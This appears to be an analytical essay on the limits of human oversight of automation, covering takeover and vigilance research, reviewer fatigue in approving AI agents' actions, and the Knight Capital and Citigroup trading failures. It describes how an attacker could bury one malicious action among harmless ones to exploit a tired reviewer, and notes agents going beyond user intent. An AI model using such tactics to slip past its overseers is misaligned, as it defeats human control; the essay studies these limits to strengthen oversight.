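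UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, sets a transition period between these two figures. The system has to keep driving after it requests a takeover. If the driver does not respond, it begins to stop the car, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Ten seconds is ample time for an alert driver to take the wheel, but the simulator evidence suggests it is too short for steering to settle. If a collision is imminent, the system has to carry out the emergency manoeuvre itself. Nuclear plants also leave the immediate response to automatic systems, but for minutes rather than seconds.

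### Watching for something that rarely happens

Takeover experiments usually begin with a signal that tells the driver to act, but many overseers have to find the signal themselves after hours in which nothing has gone wrong. Norman Mackworth studied this problem in Britain during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing targets late in their watches. In an experiment reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

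Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that sustained watching uses up mental resources, and that people get worse at it because they are working hard, not because they are bored. If that is right, shorter watches and more obvious signals should help more than telling people to concentrate. An overseer who checks an automated system at intervals may be more likely to miss a fault at the end of a shift than at the start, so a single miss rate for the whole shift would understate the risk of a miss in the last few checks.

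Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why the later stages of an intervention go worse too. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which includes taking over when the automation fails. But operators who rarely control a process by hand lose the skill, and when they take over they are likely to need more of it than usual, because something has gone wrong and the normal actions may not work. The better the automation, the less practice they get, so Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

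Knowledge of the current situation fades as well. Bainbridge observes that operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring may lack that feel when the alarm sounds and have to develop it during the fault.

Nuclear plants train operators on simulators, but there are limits to what people can rehearse. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells inspectors to treat claims about early operator action in severe accidents with considerable caution, because operators will have experienced such accidents only in exercises and perhaps in simulators that model them imperfectly.

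### Supervising AI agents

The nuclear figures describe people in unusually good conditions. The NRC notes that its IDHEAS method for plants running at power assumes control-room crews who are trained to work together in fixed teams and are carrying out required responses. Kim and colleagues assume that every task has a written procedure, or at least that crews have practised it well enough for an analyst to describe it as a procedure. They write that without either, nobody can expect the crew's actions to be credible.

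An AI agent may misread an instruction or take a series of individually reasonable steps towards the wrong goal. Often no alarm sounds, and the person supervising the agent has not seen that fault before. This makes response times longer and probably also more variable, which can matter as much. Suppose a supervisor typically needs 14.2 minutes, like the crew with the backup pump, but σ is twice as large. One response in twenty would then take at least three times as long as the typical one. With 45 minutes available, the probability of being too late would rise from 0.035% to 4.5%. The supervisor would need about 143 minutes available to bring it back down to 0.035%. The doubling is only an illustration, but it shows why a margin that is comfortable in a control room might not be enough for an unfamiliar fault.

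The crane driver is a better model for some agents. If an agent is only collecting documents, a supervisor can stop it at any sign of trouble and find out the cause afterwards. With a clear alert and a stop button, an attentive supervisor could stop it within seconds. But if an agent is halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database, stopping it may leave some records in neither place. The supervisor needs time to understand the state of the work before deciding whether to stop the agent, let it finish or reverse what it has done.

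An organisation can measure much of this itself by introducing faults into test runs without warning the supervisors, and timing how long they take to notice each fault, understand it and stop the harm. The slowest responses and the faults that nobody notices would be more informative than the average. Supervisors who know they are in a test will probably be more alert than usual, so some of the faults should come late in an ordinary shift, after the agent has made no mistakes for a long time.

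## How many decisions can one person check before approval becomes a formality?

When cases arrive faster than a person can review them, the person has to leave some unread or hurry through them all. Hurrying looks better in the records because every case then has a person's approval.

The number of decisions one person can properly check depends on how long each case takes to understand. Reviewers can also stop checking cases carefully well before they run out of time.

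### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In many US states, a company doctor has to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software flagged claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed off on the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

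One Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even working eight hours every weekday on nothing else, the director would have had less than ten seconds per claim. An outsider can make this estimate from the number of denials and a calendar, without knowing how Cigna timed its doctors.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a reply that July, Cigna (2023) said the coverage misrepresented a process for paying doctors faster. According to Cigna, the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, applies only after treatment, and matches codes without AI. It pays 94% of the claims automatically, and medical directors review those where the codes don't match. The treating doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a different code, or appeal.

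These points suggest that a wrong denial did limited harm, but they do not explain what a doctor could review in 1.2 seconds. The doctor's signature adds nothing if the codes settle a claim, and a claim that needs medical judgement requires time to open the file. Appeals were a weak safeguard, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. One patient who appealed got a $350 blood test approved seven months after having it.

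A federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit over the process to go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

### A model of a reviewer who tires

Dividing working hours by cases treats a reviewer's hundredth decision as being as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. In Turan's set-up, a coding agent proposes actions and a piece of software called a guard scores each one for risk from 0 to 100. Actions that score at or above a threshold go to a person, and the rest run automatically. The person's chance of judging an action correctly after ℓ reviews is

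r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each review, to 50% at the 50th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Turan applied this formula to 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, such as disguised commands to delete files. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. A dangerous action gets through if the guard fails to refer it or if a tired reviewer approves it. With a lower threshold, the guard misses fewer dangerous actions but the reviewer wrongly approves more.

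| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring everything is worse because each extra review makes the reviewer less likely to catch later dangerous actions. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 has done 30 reviews and has 20 more to do, half of them of dangerous actions. If the guard puts one extra action at the front of the queue, the reviewer's chance of catching each of the ten later dangerous actions drops by two percentage points, which adds 0.2 expected misses. The reviewer would catch the extra action 88% of the time if it were dangerous, so referring it is worthwhile only if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 23%.

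The result therefore depends on how well the guard selects actions, as well as on the reviewer's fatigue. If the guard picked at random which actions to refer, referring everything would be safest, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one in five dangerous actions. Referring fewer actions helps only when the guard can identify those that are probably safe.

The guard's risk scores came from real software, including a language model, but the reviewer was simulated. Turan chose the capacities, the rate of decline and the 20% floor, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire. The formula also ignores elapsed time, so the reviewer's attention does not recover after a night's sleep. A capacity of 25 is an input to the model, not an estimate of how many actions a real person can review in a day.

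Even the labels are open to dispute. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, whose labels agreed only moderately. The cautious reviewer called 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

An attacker could exploit a tiring reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In another simulation, where the reviewer has a capacity of 25, a guard that refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer lets the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. With a guard that refers 26%, the reviewer doesn't tire until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions.

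### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users accept 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate is consistent with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The share of dangerous commands that people reject is a more useful measure. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

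The decline fits Turan's model, but the model assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, and about five in six of these testers missed the danger even early on. Keeping everyone as alert as they were at the start would have raised the overall catch rate only from 13.6% to about 17%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been clicking quickly all along, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic was using the results to argue for its own automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. These problems cast doubt on the exact figures, but they don't easily explain such a large gap.

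Reviewers at work show a similar but weaker trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines how people review code that AI agents submit to software projects. Over time, approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65% approved more and 35% approved less.

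*Habituation at the Gate* finds that rising approval is better explained by habit than by reviewers learning that the agents were reliable, because reviewers put less effort into their comments as approval rose. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that someone who keeps approving may be tired or under pressure to finish, and may not trust the agent any more than before.

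### Confident reviewers who miss errors

People can also miss errors when they have only a few pieces of work to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two. Code with a silent defect passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

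Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would have revealed few of these failures.

Participants checked the code beyond what was required in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to look again. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. A participant could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

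In 35 tasks, participants ran a test that could reveal the defect. They misread the result in five of these tasks, and recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four. The other 26 account for nearly all the successes. Many reviews therefore failed because people did not know what to test.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time probably went on the repair, so a compulsory five-minute wait would not necessarily double the success rate. Still, the difference suggests that an organisation could learn more from how long reviews take than from how confident reviewers feel.

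The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so 39% is not a general estimate of how well people review code. These participants also saw far more faulty work than most overseers do, since four of their six tasks contained a defect. People who rarely see an error may look less carefully.

### How much review an agent needs

How many decisions a person has to check depends partly on how easily an organisation can tell which of an agent's answers are likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. A typical question was whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gave an answer and stated its confidence, and an oversight policy determined which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician.

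Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, or 294 versus 222 reviews in a batch of 750 audits. Sonnet 5 probably needed fewer reviews because the oversight policy could pick out its errors more easily. An agent's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how many people its owner needs to supervise it.

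Chatrath and colleagues calculate these shares from saved agent runs and an assumed model of the reviewer, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. Suppose an agent is right 72.5% of the time and an organisation wants to raise accuracy to 76% by sending a random selection of the agent's answers to reviewers. If the reviewers are right 90% of the time, they would have to review a fifth of the answers. If they are right 80% of the time, they would have to review 47%. If the heavier load then tired them until they were right only 75% of the time, even reviewing every answer would not achieve 76%.

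### More agents and less practice

A group of agents can overload a reviewer even when each agent makes few requests. If ten agents each request approval six times an hour and a proper review takes 90 seconds, the reviewer receives 60 requests an hour but can properly check only 40. After three hours, 60 requests are waiting, and reviewing them would take another hour and a half.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes several stages of this "oversight saturation". Reviewers start to trust the agents' output and stop forming their own view of the task. After repeated requests, they approve by reflex, and some disengage altogether. Eventually they may lose the knowledge they need to judge the work. All this can happen long before a serious error gets through, so the absence of such errors does not show that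 oversight is working.

Each request is also harder to understand when agents work together. The discussion behind a decision may be spread across several agents, with no single log that contains all of it. A reviewer who has time to check a single agent's request may not have time to reconstruct a chain of handoffs.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because overseeing agents wears down the skills it requires. This extends Bainbridge's problem of the unpractised operator to judgement. A programmer who approves an agent's code all day writes less code, and over time may find it harder to notice errors. Someone who learns a job with an agent from the beginning may never acquire the skill.

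They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, so if a tired reviewer's approval counts as success, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next approval even easier.

There is still little evidence that agents cause this loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on older research into automation, studies of other AI tools and users' own reports. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns documents to assess, while an agent asks people to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

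The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues supports part of the argument. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Skill in the underlying work seems to matter, and practice in using agents may be a poor substitute. But the experiment didn't follow people over time, so it can't show whether using agents erodes that skill.

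### Would fewer, better checks restore scrutiny?

A common reply is that people review badly because they get too many trivial requests with too little information. If so, the remedy is to ask them less often, at the points that matter, and to show them what is at stake. Mitchell and colleagues make several proposals of this kind, such as letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it as a whole. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends letting automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, so that people see only the rest.

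Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run a command. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted, and one review can cover many commands. But many users who rejected plans may have preferred a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans users catch. An agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond what the user intended.

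Reviewing actions together can reveal dangers that a person could miss when approving them one at a time. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file. A person might reasonably approve the first two steps separately, but would probably object to all three if they appeared together.

Better information should help too, because many prompts contain very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, does not show the code inside it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo the action.

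Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28% of silent defects in their first three tasks. After seeing their results, they fixed 51% in the last three. They checked no more often than before, but their tests were better aimed. Practice may account for some of the gain.

The effect of a visible failure may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

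Most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts, which is evidence against relying on fewer checks alone. They also added little to the automated checker, which missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. The testers caught six of those. Someone who reviews only what an automated check lets through may therefore catch very little without more time, expertise or information than these testers had. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

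Reducing the number of checks is therefore useful mainly because it gives reviewers time to do each one better. An organisation can test whether they use that time well by planting known errors in the work they review, just as it can use unannounced faults to time supervisors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking how many of these errors reviewers catch, how long they spend on each request and how long requests wait. It also recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the organisation would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

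A reviewer would have to catch 29 planted errors in a row before the organisation could be 95% confident that the reviewer's true catch rate is above 90%. If the organisation plants one error in every hundred requests, that takes 2,900 requests. Planting more would give an answer sooner but would make reviewers more watchful.

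## What happened when trading systems outran the people watching them?

Regulators have published timelines of two large failures in share trading, where automated systems act faster than any person can. Staff at Knight Capital saw the problem almost at once but took about 45 minutes to stop it. At Citigroup, a trader took more than ten minutes to notice a mistaken order and then only a few to cancel it.

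### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its routing software split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. In late July 2012, Knight updated this software for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

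The eighth server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an order marker that had once switched Power Peg on, so an order with this marker started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. But Knight had moved the counter to another part of the software in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, so it no longer stopped when the parent order was complete.

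The first sign came at about 8:01 a.m., when Knight's router processed some early orders and an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of these emails before 9:30, when the market opened and the harmful trading began. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC found that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had made these emails part of its monitoring, or if a second technician had checked the servers.

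After the market opened, Power Peg handled 212 customer orders and kept sending child orders for each. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second and about 19,000 for each customer order. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight lost over $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each minute the fault ran, though the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed the positions.

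### Why Knight's staff could not stop it

Senior staff saw a large position growing as soon as the market opened, in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order. If the position grew at an even pace, it passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to any control that would block further orders.

Knight's main monitoring tool relied entirely on people. It produced no alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. During heavy trading, it fell behind and its figures became inaccurate. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could see that something was wrong but could not quickly tell which system was causing it.

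Knight had no procedures for an incident like this and relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, the team undid the latest change by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This was an understandable guess, but those servers also still held Power Peg, and they began sending erroneous orders like the eighth.

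The staff noticed the fault quickly but kept trying to understand it. Like the crane driver, they could have stopped first and looked for the cause afterwards. The SEC concluded that Knight should have told its technology staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting the router, which carried roughly 1% of all US share trading, would also have stopped many good orders. That choice is hard to make for the first time during a crisis, which is a reason to make it in advance.

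An automatic check could have acted sooner than any person. Another part of Knight's systems had already recorded that the 212 orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

An earlier mistake could have prompted Knight to add such controls. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

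### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup's London trading business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains in its *Final Notice* (2024) that the trader mistakenly typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

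The trader then checked the order's value in a field that depended on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of minus 1 and displayed a value of minus 58 million, which was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

Next, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Reading them all at two seconds each would have taken 24 minutes. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings". A second pop-up gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

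| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:48 | The desk that normally monitors these orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 8:54 | The trader enters the order |
| 8:56 | The trader overrides the warnings, confirms the order, and selling begins |
| 8:56:40 to 8:56:46 | The covering desk's system shows 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and nobody escalates them |
| Within five minutes of the first sales | An index of European shares falls to just over 4% below its previous close |
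| 9:07 | The trader sees a large, unexpected position |
| 9:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
| 9:31 | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk |
| About four hours later | The second team has had no reply and follows up |

The trader was in the loop until the final click and had no deadline for making it. Citigroup's staff were then on the loop, with the shares already selling. The firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares by 9:10:30, or about $100 million a minute, and it lost $48 million.

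Neither monitoring team alerted the trader. While the market was falling, the covering desk, which usually watched orders from outside clients, called other trading desks and searched the news for the cause. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large banks and investment firms. The trader found the error while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million.

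Better monitoring would have reduced the damage but probably not prevented it. The trader took three and a half minutes to cancel after first suspecting a problem. If the covering desk had phoned as soon as the last of the 284 alerts appeared, and the trader had taken as long to cancel, the selling would have stopped at about nine o'clock. Assuming an even pace of selling, Citigroup would have sold about a quarter as much, but much of the fall in share prices might already have happened.

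### What the hard blocks stopped and the soft warnings did not

Citigroup's software used both hard blocks and soft warnings. The FCA's figures show what happened to the $444 billion.

| What happened | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled the orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trader cancelled orders because of soft warnings | 0 | $0 |
| The trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
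| Automatic controls suspended orders after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders could still trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup sold the shares | Parts of 283 of the orders above | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks limited each order in the basket to $2 billion and 200 million shares, but London had no hard block on the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion, which would have cancelled the entire basket. London had only a soft warning for baskets worth over $100 million. The mistaken basket triggered that warning, but the warning could not show the total without the price feed and was at the bottom of the list of 711 warnings.

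Citigroup could have made the first pop-up much easier to read, but the trader also clicked through the second one, which showed the $196 billion clearly. The incident may still make soft warnings look worse than they are, because regulators have no incident to investigate when a trader reads a warning and cancels the order.

Hard blocks also miss smaller mistakes. Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block in London eleven days after the incident. If a trader entered $580 million instead of $58 million, the basket would still be well below that limit. The $100 million soft warning would appear but would help only if the trader took it seriously.

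Traders on this desk had reason to ignore such warnings. In November 2020, a trader there closed a pop-up that had flagged a real problem, and explained that traders often saw it because of data and price-limit issues. Frequent warnings of this kind often lead to approval fatigue. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft limits.

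Automatic controls become less useful when people loosen them. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and did not review it until after the incident on 2 May 2022. The control suspended only eight orders that day. The FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%.

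Controls can also fail without anyone noticing. In 2021, Citigroup's technology staff switched off a redundant check at the business's request, and a software bug disabled several other controls with it. That May, one client's order began generating about 600 orders a second. The risk staff received no alerts, because the bug had disabled the control that would have sent them. The exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's IT team asked a trading desk for approval to cancel the order and finished cancelling it at 14:45. By then the system had generated 1,066,493 orders. At about 600 a second, over half of them came in the 18 minutes after the exchange noticed.

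### The US Market Access Rule

The SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) was already in force when Knight's router failed. It covers brokers that trade directly on the markets or give their customers access. These brokers must have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have the wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. They must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The rule relies mainly on limits set in advance and does not specify how quickly people must respond.

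Knight had assessed itself and concluded that it complied with the rule. Its staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Some brokers still have similar weaknesses. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the body that oversees US brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable limits or exclude some types of order from price controls. It also criticises poor procedures for changing credit and capital limits during the day. A firm should require approval for each change, record the reason, and restore the original limits after temporary changes.

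FINRA also recommends that staff write down why they release a soft-blocked order, and that a supervisor review their reasons. This would make careless overrides easier to detect before they cause a loss. FINRA does not say how many firms have each problem, so its findings cannot show whether controls are improving overall.

### Five seconds for the alert, no fixed time for the person

European rules are more specific about time. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that use trading algorithms, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team must monitor its trading in real time. Their systems must produce an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, and the firm must then take remedial action "as soon as possible".

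The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a companion regulation for exchanges and other trading venues, explains the difference. Alerts must be as close to instantaneous as technology allows to be effective, so the limit is five seconds. Responses should also be as quick as possible, but only within what reasonable efficiency and spending on systems allow.

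On average, Knight made about 7,400 trades and lost about $850,000 every five seconds. That is less than 0.2% of what it lost in 45 minutes. At Citigroup, the 284 alerts appeared within seconds, but the trader cancelled the order almost 14 minutes later. A limit on alert times therefore covers only a small part of the delay in either case.

There are good reasons not to set a single deadline for people. The right response depends on the fault, and stopping abruptly can cause other problems. The EU regulation requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. Someone trying to meet a deadline might also make a hasty change like the one that worsened the fault at Knight.

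But "as soon as possible" makes it hard to judge before an incident whether a firm can respond quickly enough. A regulator could instead ask each firm to time its staff in unannounced drills and compare the results with how quickly losses from a fault could exceed the firm's limits. At Knight, this comparison would have shown that no person could react fast enough to keep the account within its $2 million limit.

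The regulation also has several requirements that make a quick response possible:

- Firms need a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. It cannot reverse trades that have already happened, such as the $1.4 billion of shares that Citigroup sold.
- Firms must test their communication channels, including contact procedures outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.
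- Trading systems must switch off automatically after an algorithm has repeated its strategy a set number of times, and stay off until a designated person turns them back on.

The automatic switch-off is probably the best protection against a slow human response. If people take a long time to understand the fault, trading stays paused longer, but the loss does not keep growing.

### What regulators found in 2025 and 2026

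Recent reviews suggest that firms have most of the automatic controls in place but do not always manage them well. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. But in some cases it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. Some firms also had only a few people to handle a large number of alerts about possible market abuse. The FCA asked two firms to formally attest that they would make the necessary improvements, according to *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The review does not report how quickly staff responded to alerts about malfunctioning algorithms.

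*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), draws on a review that followed a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Some of Citigroup's mistaken orders traded on Nordic exchanges that year. The briefing explains how supervisors expect firms to apply the existing rules, but it is not binding, so it cannot add a deadline for human responses.

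According to ESMA, firms must have hard blocks, and a limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as one. It strongly recommends adding soft blocks, and suggests that traders should have to take an active step to override them, such as re-entering the order's details. That would be harder to do by reflex than clicking a button, but Citigroup's trader might have typed 58 million into the same wrong box again. Asking for the total value in dollars would be a better test, because the trader would have to notice that it did not match the order.

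ESMA also expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the size of the parent order, which would have caught Knight's fault. It does not consider an IT department suitable as the independent monitor, because IT staff lack the power and procedures to challenge a trader. Multiple soft-block triggers should also alert the monitoring staff, so that a trader who dismisses hundreds of warnings is not the only person who sees them.

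The briefing also notes that some firms use AI models to generate trading signals, which conventional trading software often acts on without anyone intervening. ESMA asks firms to consider the resulting risks when they set their limits. The EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, so the Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems do not apply.

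## Do automatic trading halts give people time to decide?

Knight and Citigroup lacked limits that would have blocked their own orders in time. Stock exchanges also have circuit breakers, which halt trading for everyone if the price of a share or an index moves too far.

A circuit breaker's designers must choose what to measure, how far it can move before trading stops, how long the halt lasts and how trading restarts. The restart is easy to overlook. In normal trading, an exchange matches an urgent sell order with the best buyer available at that instant, so the price drops if there are few buyers. During a typical halt, traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, but nothing trades. The exchange then restarts trading with an auction that sets a single price for all the orders that have built up. An urgent seller can therefore trade with anyone who placed a buy order during the halt.

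US exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988. The Dow Jones index had fallen 22.6% in one day the year before, as the stock exchange IEX recounts in *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers*. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the finance professor Hui Chen says regulators wanted to let everybody "take a deep breath and gather some information" before trading again.

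### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a US mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It therefore sold faster when trading was heavier, even if trading was heavy because the market was falling.

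The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their joint findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes this report and adds an analysis of who traded. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' remaining orders totaled fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace, the algorithm alone would have used these up in under half a minute, and there were many other sellers.

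At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Stop orders are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next.

Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and prices steadied. Testifying to the US Senate on behalf of CME, Duffy (2010) said the E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and rose nearly 4% to 1,097 in the next three minutes.

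In five seconds, someone already at a screen can cancel an order but cannot find out why the market has fallen or get permission to buy. So the first new buyers were probably software, or people who had already decided what they would pay. CME Group credits the pause with letting participants enter, change or cancel orders, but does not distinguish people from programs.

According to CME Group, the selling algorithm sold more than half of its contracts while the market was recovering, so the recovery did not depend on the fund company noticing the fall and stopping the sale. CME Group also argues that the algorithm was a minor cause because it made under 5% of sales in the last three and a half minutes before the low. CME Group operates the market, so it has an interest in showing that its systems worked.

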